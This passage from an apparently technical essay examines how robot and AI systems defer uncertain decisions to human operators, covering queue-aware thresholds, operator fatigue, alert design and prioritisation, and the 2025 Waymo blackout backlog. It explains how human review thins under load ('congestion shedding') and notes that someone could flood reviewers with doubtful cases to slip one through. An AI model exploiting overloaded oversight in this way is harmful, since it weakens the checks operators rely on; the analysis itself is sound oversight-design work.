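If experts answered immediately, *M*(*b*) would equal *r* and this would be Chow's rule. But *M*(*b*) rises as the queue grows, so the threshold falls. Each confidence level has its own queue limit, beyond which the system accepts the answer instead of deferring it.

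In their experiments, Saketos and colleagues set *L* to 1, *r* to 0.25 and the holding cost to 0.03, and gave the experts a 35% chance of clearing a question each round. With these values, the threshold in the last round, when no more questions will come, is 0.69 for an empty queue and falls by about 0.086 for each question in the queue.

| Share of answers that are right | Longest queue at which the system still defers |
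|---|---|
| 0.65 | Empty |
| 0.60 | 1 question |
| 0.50 | 2 questions |
| 0.30 | 4 questions |

Earlier in the run the thresholds are lower, because a deferral can also delay questions that have yet to arrive.

The system does not know *h* at the start, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and an expert reviews it. A few lucky answers at one level could persuade it to accept everything at that level, after which it would receive no evidence of its mistake. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of each *h*:

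1. For each confidence level, count the reviewed answers, *n*, and the share of them that were right.
2. Find the lowest accuracy *q* for which *n* × kl(share right, *q*) is at most log *T* + log log *T*. Here *T* is the number of rounds and kl, the relative entropy, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A level with no reviews gets an estimate of zero.
3. Calculate the cost of one more deferral at the current queue length, as if these low estimates were the true accuracies.
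4. Defer the question if the estimate for its level is below the resulting threshold.

With 100,000 rounds, 18 right answers out of 20 give an estimate of 0.34, while 180 out of 200 give 0.75. Cases at levels with few reviews are therefore more likely to go to the experts, but the penalty for queueing still limits how many do.

Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected extra cost compared with the best policy that knows every *h* from the start. Regret grows no faster than √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors. If every accuracy is at least γ away from the thresholds, regret grows only in proportion to *K* log *T* ÷ γ. The extra cost per question therefore shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. These results don't limit the number of errors, because they apply to total cost, in which shorter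 queues can make up for wrong answers.

The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. Two small Qwen models each answered every question 20 times, and the number of matching answers set the confidence level. In runs of 100,000 questions, the experts could review about 35%. A less cautious variant of KL-PBD had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set, and its regret was as little as a quarter of the original's. A rule that took the share of matching answers as the true accuracy was competitive on the mathematics problems, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times the variant's. There, even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller. Taking the queue into account generally reduced regret greatly when the experts were slow, but did not help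 when they answered immediately.

The simulated experts were always right and never hurried, so the experiments test how well the queue is controlled but not how well people check answers under pressure. The model also assumes that answers at a given confidence level are equally reliable in quiet and busy periods. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies a related problem in customer service, where the platform must learn how quickly its human staff work as well as how often its chatbot succeeds. Handling times at the plant will also change as operators gain experience, so a queue-based rule needs updated timings.

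To use such a rule at the plant, a designer can calculate the thresholds for each queue length in advance and store them in a table. A check that times out leaves the queue, so software that treats the shorter queue as spare capacity will send more alerts to an operator who has just missed several. One remedy is to count recently expired checks as if they were still waiting.

### Thresholds that follow fatigue

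An operator with a short queue may also be tired, and tired operators catch fewer errors. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision to defer depend on how many cases the person has already handled. It models human accuracy as rising during a warm-up and then declining, slowly at first, fastest midway through the decline, and slowly again near a minimum. In one example with a 200-case session, accuracy starts at 90% and approaches 100% after 10 cases. It falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

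Their system, FALCON, learns by trial and error in simulation. For each case, it considers the image and the person's workload so far, then assigns the case to the person or the machine. Sending a case to the person now makes that person less reliable later, so the system can learn to save the person's effort for cases where it matters more. The designer sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to the person. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside these limits.

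Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. It was more accurate than four earlier methods at every division of work between person and machine, and it also did well with fatigue curves not used in training. But the people were simulated, and their fatigue followed the same family of curves in training and testing. The comparison therefore shows that taking fatigue into account helps if fatigue follows such a curve, but it does not test whether real people's fatigue does.

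Two of the simulation's assumptions fit the plant poorly. The first is that cases the machine handles do not tire the person, whereas the plant's operator also has to watch the fleet between alerts. The second is that the person does not recover before the session ends. If operators at the plant recover during short breaks, as the students in Lee and colleagues' air traffic task seemed to, a count of cases since the start of the shift will overstate their fatigue, and a break may restore more accuracy than changing the threshold. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites fatigue measurements from radiology residents and air traffic controllers, but a designer would still need a fatigue curve for the specific task.

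Once someone has measured such a curve, the designer can put it into the cost formulas and recalculate both thresholds, as for a hurried operator. Lowering only the upper threshold would mean fewer checks, but it would leave a tired operator responsible for proposals that now need a handover.

### Less checking in busy hours

Under all these rules, a decision that would be checked in a quiet period can go through unchecked in a busy one. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call this congestion shedding and derive it as the best policy in a model of automated decisions with a queue for human review. As the queue grows, their system "deliberately automates tasks that it would have reviewed under lighter loads". Their proof assumes that the minimum of two convex cost functions is convex, which is not true in general. But Saketos and colleagues establish the same falling threshold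 in their own model, so the pattern doesn't depend on that proof.

Suppose a robot at the plant reads a gauge with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. In a quiet hour, when the price on operator time is zero, the upper threshold is 0.9875, so the reading goes to the operator. The operator's check catches 80% of errors, which leaves a 1% chance of a wrong reading in the log. In a busy hour, when the price is 1.1, the threshold falls to 0.9325. The robot then logs the same reading unchecked, and the chance that it is wrong is 5%, five times as high as in the quiet hour.

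A fixed threshold does not avoid this problem, because an overloaded operator misses checks or rushes them. When some checks must be dropped, a queue-based threshold selects which to drop better than a timeout does. Suppose the system goes ahead by default and the decisions in the uncertain band have an average confidence of 0.80. Each check that times out at random then lets through 0.16 more errors on average (a 20% chance of an error, times the 80% of errors that a check would catch). If the system instead drops checks at the top of the band, where confidence is about 0.95, each dropped check lets through 0.04 more errors on average.

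The objection is stronger when the same cause makes the operator busy and the robots unreliable. Frost on the dials produces more alerts and also more errors among readings with high confidence. A rule that responds only to the queue will then accept lower confidence scores just as those scores become less trustworthy. Wang and Rachev model this case by letting the system's reliability change over time, and find that the system should send more cases to people when reliability falls, provided that the extra risk outweighs the harm from extra congestion. To apply this, the plant needs a separate signal that conditions have changed, such as a frost sensor or a novelty detector. In settings such as fraud detection, someone could also exploit a queue-based rule by flooding the reviewers with doubtful cases before submitting the one they want accepted.

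### Safety floors, slower robots and extra staff

To limit how far the standard can fall, the designer can set a fixed safety floor, a confidence level below which no decision goes ahead unchecked, however long the queue. At the plant, the floor could be 0.88, the upper threshold that fills the 42-minute budget when the lower one is fixed at 0.625. The upper threshold can still change with the queue, but it can't fall below 0.88. For the floor to hold, the system must also not go ahead by default when a check goes unanswered.

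Staff may not have time for the checks that a floor requires. Wang and Rachev prove that if the required reviews, averaged over good and bad conditions, take more time than the staff have, then either the queue grows without limit or the system breaks the floor. The only remedies then are more staff or fewer incoming tasks. Even if the plant's staff have enough time on average, a long backlog can build up in bad conditions. Suppose frost occurs a tenth of the time and doubles the time needed for required alerts to 84 minutes an hour. The long-run average is 46 minutes, which one operator can manage, but four frosty hours in a row leave a backlog of 96 minutes, which takes more than five ordinary hours to clear.

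| Response in a frosty hour | Work for each operator | Average wait | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor alone | 84 minutes | Grows while the frost lasts | Robots hold until someone answers |
| Floor, with the fleet at half speed | 42 minutes | 2.4 minutes | Half the inspections |
| Floor, with a second operator | 42 minutes | About 1 minute | A trained person on call |

Both remedies bring utilisation down to 70%, but adding a second operator shortens the wait more, because an alert waits only if both operators are busy. This calculation assumes they share one queue and can each handle every kind of alert.

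*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing software agents, uses the same queueing theory to decide whether staffing is adequate. It compares the expected wait with how long an action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer, the designer has to add operators, send them fewer cases, block that type of action or refuse it by default. With a reversal window of two minutes, the plant would pass with a second operator and fail with the fleet at half speed. Passing is a minimum requirement, since some alerts wait much longer than the average. Refusal by default also causes delays, because a robot that may not act has to hold.

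The system can slow the fleet within seconds, while a second operator may need several minutes to arrive and learn what is happening. The plant could therefore slow the robots as soon as the required work exceeds its limit, call the second operator, and return to full speed once that person has taken over part of the queue. Slowing down would not suit a machine that has to keep moving, such as an aircraft, so the second operator there needs to be on duty before the busy period begins.

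## Showing, ordering and grouping alerts

Slower robots and extra staff reduce the number of alerts each operator handles. The design and order of the alerts affect how long each one takes and whether the operator catches the error. At the plant, an operator takes 40 seconds to do a check and spends 12 of them regaining context. A well-designed alert can shorten those 12 seconds.

### What an alert must contain

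An operator who has just been dealing with another robot needs four things from an alert: the proposed action, the reason for doubt, the time left to answer, and what the robot will do if no answer comes in time. A robot in the defer state has no proposal, so its alert gives the holding position instead.

| | Check | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Log 4.2 bar | None; holding clear of the walkway |
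| Reason for doubt | Glare hides the dial between 3 and 5 bar | Fallen cable tray, no trusted route |
| Time left | 1 minute 50 seconds | Can hold here for 20 minutes |
| If nobody answers | Logs the reading as unverified and photographs the gauge on the next pass | Keeps holding; the alert passes to the shift supervisor |

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tried a similar alert on a small experimental ferry supervised from shore. A model that interprets images chose a short, cautious path, and the operator's screen showed the path and a brief reason for it, such as a flag that meant divers might be in the water. The ferry followed the path until the operator took over with a joystick. In five sessions, operators preferred short text, wanted a permanent display of who was in control, and asked how long ago the system had last detected the hazard.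 These responses suggest what to test, but five sessions are too few to settle a design.

The same project is also relevant to choosing what the system does by default when the operator doesn't respond in time. On 40 harbour scenes, human judges found the model's chosen path acceptable in 68% and holding position in 45%. The sample is too small to measure the difference precisely, but holding position is clearly not always a safe default. Christensen and colleagues also cite takeover times of more than 20 seconds on inland vessels, even in simplified scenarios. If the response window is shorter than the time people need, the system will take the default action however good the alert is.

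The reason for doubt needs careful wording. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the screen also showed how the program had scored each vehicle. Showing the scores raised the share of right advice that students accepted from 86% to 91% and made their correct decisions about a second faster. But students rejected wrong advice about as often with the scores (73%) as without them (72%). An explanation of why the robot prefers 4.2 bar may therefore just make it easier for the operator to agree. A message such as "Glare hides the dial between 3 and 5 bar" directs the operator to the part of the picture where an error is likely.

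### Two-state and graded alarms

Designers often set an alarm's threshold low to avoid missing real dangers, but this produces many false alarms. After enough of these, operators lose trust in the alarm and respond less often or more slowly, even when the danger is real. Breznitz described this cry-wolf effect in 1984. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that people who can look at the underlying data tend to check most doubtful alarms instead of ignoring them. Checking protects against missed dangers but takes time from other work.

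Sorkin and colleagues proposed the likelihood alarm as a remedy, but their 1988 experiment had only four participants and found a benefit only under high workload. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. The participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container of finished product every eight seconds. Some had a two-state alarm, green or red, and the others had a graded alarm that added amber for possibly faulty containers.

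Both systems raised the same number of alerts. The graded system showed red for 16 of every 100 containers, of which 14 were faulty, and amber for its other alerts. Some participants in each group could open a picture of the container before deciding. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each wrong decision about a container, so they had a reason not to spend all their time on alerts.

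People with the graded alarm trusted it more, made fewer wrong decisions about containers and completed more orders. Access to the picture improved decisions with both alarms, but only people with the two-state alarm completed fewer orders when they had it. This fits the idea that people with the graded alarm act on red at once and check only on amber.

Wiczorek and Manzey did not measure response times. They cite an air traffic experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), which suggested that additional false alarms slow responses to graded alarms more than they slow responses to two-state alarms. However, the alarm levels in that experiment represented distances between aircraft, so Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that it tested a likelihood alarm.

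The benefit also depends on how easy checking is. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, graded alarms had no advantage over two-state ones when checking became harder. At the plant, the picture of the gauge should therefore be in the alert itself, not on another screen. Adding more levels may not help much. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared alarms with two, three and four levels and noted that users might respond the same way to the two lower alert levels to keep things simple.

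### Why the middle level gets fewer responses

Splitting alerts into two levels makes one level more credible and the other less so. Someone checked every decision from one hour at the plant, and the robots' best option was wrong in 27 of the 72 flagged cases.

| Alert | Number an hour | Robot's best option wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state alert | 72 | 27 | 38% |
| Uncertain | 60 | 18 | 30% |
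| Defer | 12 | 9 | 75% |

In seven out of ten checks, the robot turns out to be right, so an operator who responds to alerts according to how often they reveal an error will answer checks less readily than two-state alerts. Yet the checks contain two-thirds of the flagged errors. If the robots go ahead when nobody answers, and a check catches 80% of errors, an operator who ignores half the checks lets through about seven more errors an hour. Stopped robots are hard to ignore, so under pressure an operator is likely to neglect the checks first.

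People may instead treat every uncertain proposal as wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft along with the system's current confidence. Many pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. At the plant, an operator with this habit would reject 42 good proposals an hour.

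The label "uncertain" covers both a doubtful gauge reading and a valve that is about to close. The alert should therefore also show the consequence of an error, so that operators don't mistake moderate confidence for moderate importance.

### Advice marked "somewhat" or "highly" confident

Of the 131 students choosing uninhabited vehicles, 67 also saw a label on each recommendation saying "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They learned beforehand that these labels meant 60% and 90% confidence, and the program was right that often. Overall, they were no more accurate and no faster than the 64 students who saw no labels, and their workload was no lower. But the labels changed how they responded to individual recommendations.

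| | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The labels affected how inclined students were to agree with the program, but didn't make them better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. When wrong advice was labeled "highly" confident, students followed it more than a third of the time. Accurate confidence labels can therefore make rare high-confidence errors harder to catch.

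The lack of an overall benefit applies to people who must judge every case. The students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and could not skip the high-confidence ones. At the plant, the three states are mainly meant to let the operator leave 1,128 decisions an hour alone, which this experiment did not test.

### Uncertain signals or silence

A designer worried about false alarms might have the system report only what it is sure of. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019) compared this approach with reporting uncertain information too, in a driving simulator study with 14 people. They drove at about 120 km/h in fog that hid everything more than 33 metres away, wearing a belt with 16 vibrating motors. When a vehicle was less than nine seconds from a collision, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from.

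In a simulated tunnel, the car's sensors could identify another vehicle's lane only within 33 metres. Beyond that distance, the belt either stayed silent or swept a vibration back and forth across the possible lanes. A driver closing in on a car travelling at 80 km/h would close a 33-metre gap in three seconds, and the sweeping signal added about six seconds of warning.

Driessen recorded the drivers' minimum time to collision in these encounters. It averaged 1.24 seconds when the belt gave only confident signals and 2.59 seconds when it also gave uncertain ones. On an open road in the same fog, where the sensors could always identify the lane, it was 3.9 seconds. Warnings came equally early in the last two conditions, so the difference between them probably reflects the value of knowing the lane.

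An uncertain signal was much better than silence in this situation. However, the belt never gave an early signal without showing its uncertainty, so the benefit may have come from the earlier warning alone. The benefit also depended on what drivers could see for themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the usefulness of the belt with uncertain signals at 1.37 in fog but only 0.16 in rain that did not block their view.

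### When an expected alert is missing

People also react when a signal they expect is missing. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people watched videos from simulated fleets of three, five, seven or nine driverless cars and decided which cars needed a remote driver. Each video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the car had been stationary, and a message such as "Stopped In Congestion". The border normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill, to show that the car had stopped but was expected to move again. In each 15-minute trial, Bogg and Birrell removed the amber alert from one car's final stop.

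Bogg and Birrell expected people to overlook more cars that needed help without the alert. Instead, people intervened significantly more often, both when the car needed help and when it did not. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border had reassured people by making the car seem aware of its situation, and that without it they felt a need to act. A simpler explanation is that the border presumably stayed green, which was supposed to mean that the car was moving, while the picture showed a stationary car. The altered event always came last for that car, which may also have affected the result.

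The messages had a stronger effect than the colours. People sent help 92% of the time when a car displayed a request for it, and sent none 94% of the time when there was no request. Following the messages this closely is useful if the requests appear at the right moments, but it gives little protection when a car signals confidence and is wrong.

People were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. Passengers getting in or out accounted for 54% of the needless interventions, and participants complained that they could not tell how these stops were progressing. A robot that holds for a long time should therefore update its message, for example to report that it is still waiting for a door to open.

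Bogg and Birrell recommend showing a message when a car is performing as expected and none when it is unsure. This would be a mistake for a three-state signal, because the operator could not tell an unsure robot from one that has lost its radio link. Driessen points to a similar ambiguity in driver assistance that switches itself off selectively, where the driver cannot tell whether silence means the road is clear.

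### Calibrated confidence in security triage

Security analysts face a similar problem when software flags suspicious network traffic and they have to escalate or close each alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compared three displays for this work, using only simulated analysts. The simulation represented an analyst's reaction to each display as a fixed threshold and applied it to the output of two classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest.

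| Display | Simulated analyst escalates if | Attacks missed (regression / forest) | False alarms (regression / forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | Raw probability is at least 0.5 | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | Raw probability is at least 0.7 | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence, uncertainty and advice based on costs | Calibrated probability is at least 0.091 | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

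The last threshold, 0.091, is 1 ÷ 11, which follows from treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Because the threshold and the calibration change together, the comparison cannot show how much calibration contributed. The lower threshold alone would probably have produced much of the improvement. The uncertainty label contributed nothing, because it was meant to make the analyst escalate alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, and the 0.091 threshold already escalates all of those.

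The lower threshold also creates far more work. With logistic regression, the simulated analyst escalates 28,844 more alerts than with the label alone, and the simulation does not limit how many an analyst can investigate. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 40 people but leave it for future work. Their simulation supports setting thresholds by cost but does not show how real analysts respond to calibrated confidence.

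### Which alert to answer first

If the plant's operator answers alerts in order of arrival, checks and handovers both wait 27 minutes on average at 97% utilisation. The operator can instead finish the current alert and then always take a waiting handover before any check. The average waits become

wait for handovers = *R* ÷ (1 − *ρh*)

wait for checks = *R* ÷ ((1 − *ρh*) × (1 − *ρ*))

- *R* is the average time the operator still needs for the alert in progress when a new one arrives, counting zero if the operator is free. It equals λ × E[S²] ÷ 2, the top half of the earlier queueing formula, or 53.7 seconds.
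- *ρh* is the share of the operator's time that handovers take up, 0.3.
- *ρ* is total utilisation, 0.967.

A new handover waits only for the alert in progress and any handovers ahead of it, so total utilisation affects its wait only through *R*. A check waits for everything already in the queue and for handovers that arrive later and overtake it. Handovers therefore wait about 77 seconds (53.7 ÷ 0.7), and checks wait about 38 minutes (77 ÷ 0.033).

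| Checks an hour | Utilisation | All alerts, in order of arrival | Handovers, if served first | Checks, if served second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 97% | 27 minutes | 77 seconds | 38 minutes |
| 30 | 63% | 110 seconds | 58 seconds | 157 seconds |

At 97% utilisation, serving handovers first reduces the average number of stopped robots in the queue from about five to 0.3. But it doesn't give operators more time, and because handovers take longer than checks, the average wait across all alerts rises from 27 to 32 minutes. The 38-minute figure assumes that checks never expire. At 63% utilisation, serving handovers first adds only 47 seconds to the average wait for a check.

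The operator could also interrupt a check when a handover arrives. This would halve the average wait for handovers at 97% utilisation, to about 39 seconds, but the operator would have to regain the context of each interrupted check.

Whether handovers should go first depends on how much harm the delays do. Suppose one alert of each kind is waiting. Taking the handover first delays the check by 90 seconds, while taking the check first delays the handover by 40 seconds. The handover should go first if each second of delay does at least 2.25 times as much harm for the stopped robot as for the check. Taking checks first would give a much shorter average wait over all alerts, about 16 minutes, but stopped robots would wait 80 minutes. Judging the plant by its average response time would therefore encourage the wrong order.

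### When a deadline should outrank the state

Delaying a check may cost nothing until its response window closes, when the default takes effect and the chance to correct the decision may be gone. An order based only on state ignores this. Suppose the operator has just become free and three alerts are waiting:

| Alert | Time left | Handling time | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, defer: blocked walkway | 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Keeps holding; the alert passes to the supervisor |
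| Robot B, uncertain: proposes closing a valve to stop a suspected leak | 70 seconds | 40 seconds | Leaves the valve open |
| Robot C, uncertain: doubtful gauge reading | 50 seconds | 40 seconds | Logs the reading as unverified and repeats it later |

If the operator takes robot A's handover first, the checks for robots B and C both expire. If the operator takes the earliest deadline first, robot C gets its answer after 40 seconds, but robot B's would come at 80 seconds, ten seconds too late. The best order is B, then A. Robot C's check expires, which does little harm, and robot A waits only 40 seconds.

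Software can apply the same reasoning by subtracting the expected handling time from the time left. A check should move ahead of the handovers when this margin is close to zero and letting the default take effect would do more harm than keeping the other robots waiting. If the margin is negative, the operator is unlikely to answer in time, so the check should not go ahead of one the operator can still answer in time. Handovers can have short deadlines too, so a robot that has stopped in front of a fire door should go ahead of one that is safely parked.

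Earlier alerts give operators more time to respond but are based on less evidence. For automated cars, Nonoyama, Takahashi and Karikawa (2025), in *Study on Effectiveness of Advisory Preliminary Alarms on Driver's Behavior*, propose an advisory alert while there is time to spare and a more reliable one when time is short. An inspection robot could similarly flag a doubtful gauge as it approaches, then withdraw the alert if a closer picture is clear.

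### Grouping alerts with one cause

Grouping alerts saves the most time when one decision about the cause settles every case. For example, when low sun falls on a row of gauges, ten robots may send checks with the same reason for doubt. Answering them separately takes 400 seconds. If the software combines them into one alert, the operator can tell all ten robots to photograph the gauges again later, which takes about as long as a single check. Grouping saves less time if the operator has to confirm the ten readings, which means looking at ten pictures. Even if the operator spends 12 seconds regaining the context only once, this takes 292 seconds.

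Skilled operators already narrow down a burst of alarms. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1972 study by Duncan in which a skilled operator facing seven simultaneous alarms appeared never to use more than four, and often used only one. A grouped alert can put the probable cause first, but it should keep the individual alerts accessible in case that cause is wrong.

A group also needs its own place in the queue. If a power fault stops ten robots and one 90-second answer can restart them all, each second of delay keeps ten robots idle instead of one. The group should therefore usually come before single handovers. It should also take the earliest deadline among its members, or one of them may time out while the alert appears to have plenty of time left.

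The danger of grouping alerts is that one wrong answer affects many machines. Suppose the operator gets 2% of handovers wrong. Across ten robots, that means 0.2 errors on average, whether the operator answers for them separately or as a group. But a group answer sends all ten robots wrong one time in fifty, while ten separate answers are almost never all wrong if the errors are independent. Separate answers also give the operator a chance to see the first robot fail and correct the other nine.

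The average number of errors also rises if the software puts a robot in the wrong group. Nine robots may have stopped because of the power fault, while the tenth stopped at the same moment because a technician was kneeling in its path. "Resume" is the right answer for the nine, but sending it to the tenth would endanger the technician. Matching reports are weak evidence of a shared cause, since robots with the same software can all make the same mistake.

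The software should group alerts only when it has evidence of a common cause, such as robots on the same power circuit, and not just because they arrived in the same minute. The display should list the robots in each group and highlight any whose picture or sensor readings differ from the rest. If there is time, one robot can carry out the operator's answer first, and the others can follow once it succeeds. Each action that is hard to reverse needs its own answer. For example, an operator can send ten robots back to photograph their gauges with one answer, but should have to answer separately for each of ten valves to be closed.

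## What happens when operators cannot keep up

Even when alerts are clear and in a sensible order, one event can create more work in an hour than operators can do. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025. City officials and a state regulator later questioned the company, so the record of what went wrong is unusually full.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it should cross. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment. A car that asked was in the uncertain state and waited in place if no answer came.

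The cars coped well at first. As the blackout continued into the evening, they encountered more dark traffic signals and sent more requests than remote workers could answer promptly, and some cars remained stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company told city supervisors that it had not suspended service sooner because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. PG&E had also predicted that power would return sooner than it did.

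Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, it also counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. A car that waited and then crossed may appear in both counts, so the 7,000 crossings don't show how long the cars held up other traffic. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, an average of about two long stops per car, so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars confuse stops with cars.

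At least three cars hindered emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, so people trying to report blocked streets also had to wait.

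Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Missy Cummings, who ran the experiments with simulated aircraft and missiles, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "this is not an edge case," because California often loses power. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

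Waymo's account largely supports Koopman. The company says its confirmation requests worked in smaller outages and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. It is harder to tell whether Waymo had too few people or managed the queue badly. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The company told supervisors that it had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 were on duty, each would have had about 43 cars, close to the plant's 40 robots. But Waymo would not tell supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, and in January it had withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

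### Changes, new rules and later incidents

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives said the company had also revised its response to outages, improved staffing for major incidents and created a triage system for operational problems. They did not say how many people it had added.

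California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert gives 1 July as the start date for their emergency provisions. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and that local officials can close areas to driverless vehicles during emergencies. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules also set training and licensing standards for remote staff, require more reports of immobilised vehicles, and let the department limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

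Most of this was under way before the blackout. The 30-second requirement comes from a 2024 state law, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the draft rules went out for comment in April 2025. The 30-second limit also applies to calls from first responders, but the December backlog began with requests from the cars. A company could therefore answer every call on time and still leave its cars waiting. The power to limit fleet size addresses the problem more directly, because a regulator could use it when a fleet grows too large for its support staff.

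*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again in July 2026, when idling cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and obstructed traffic for hours. In November, Waymo recalled its cars to correct how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic, according to *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan). The recall matters for the next blackout because police had to direct traffic by hand during the last one. A car that can handle a dark signal may still need help when an officer is directing traffic there.

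### One cause, many alerts

The blackout made many cars uncertain for the same reason at the same time, and there is little evidence of this risk on ordinary days. The invented plant's 40 robots have the same cameras and software, and low sun or frost can affect most of them within minutes. Suppose the plant runs at 63% utilisation, with 30 checks and 12 handovers an hour. The robots then grade 2.5% of their decisions uncertain. If each decision became uncertain independently of the others, nearly every hour would bring between 14 and 46 checks. An hour with 180 checks would be 28 standard deviations above the average, so a planner who assumed independence would treat it as impossible.

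One hour with 180 checks in a 40-hour week raises average utilisation from 63% to 67.5%. This is still below the planning limit of 70%, so the weekly average does not show that operators were overloaded during that hour.

The shared cause can also reduce the operator's capacity. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who monitors the boat's computer network alongside other duties. The technician is busiest in shallow, crowded water, where an intrusion would also do the most damage. They propose estimating the technician's spare capacity from data the boat already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. They have not tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts.

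### How long a backlog lasts

Suppose the uncertain share at the plant rises from 2.5% to 15% for one hour and then returns to normal:

- 180 checks at 40 seconds each take 7,200 seconds.
- 12 handovers at 90 seconds each take 1,080 seconds.
- The operator has 3,600 seconds for 8,280 seconds of work, so 4,680 seconds, or 78 minutes, remain unfinished.
- In each normal hour that follows, new alerts take 2,280 seconds and leave 1,320 for the backlog.
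- Clearing it takes 4,680 ÷ 1,320 hours, or about three and a half hours.

An alert that arrives at the end of the bad hour waits 78 minutes if the operator answers in order of arrival. If the operator takes handovers first, the backlog consists of 117 checks.

An operator who usually works at 80% utilisation would need six and a half hours to clear the same backlog. With the plant's original 60 checks an hour, the operator would have only two minutes an hour to spare and would need 39 hours. If every alert took 25% longer during the bad hour, the operator at 63% utilisation would need more than five hours.

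### When nobody answers

The calculation assumes that the robots keep working and every check waits for an answer. The default action on timeout changes both assumptions. If robots go ahead when the response window closes, the 117 unanswered checks expire and leave no backlog. If the robots' proposals are right 80% of the time and a check catches 80% of errors, about 19 additional errors get through. Glare may also have pushed all the readings in the same direction.

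If each robot waits for its answer instead, the backlog limits itself because waiting robots raise no new alerts. In these conditions, the operator can answer about 83 alerts an hour, and each working robot raises 4.8. By the end of the hour, about 17 robots are working and 23 are waiting. No unchecked proposal takes effect, but more than half the robots are stopped wherever they were when they raised their alerts.

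| Default | What the robot does | Harm if nobody answers | Added problem in a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Carries out its proposal | An unchecked error takes effect | Many robots can make the same error |
| Hold | Waits where it is, ready to continue | It occupies the space and drains its battery | Robots can block one another |
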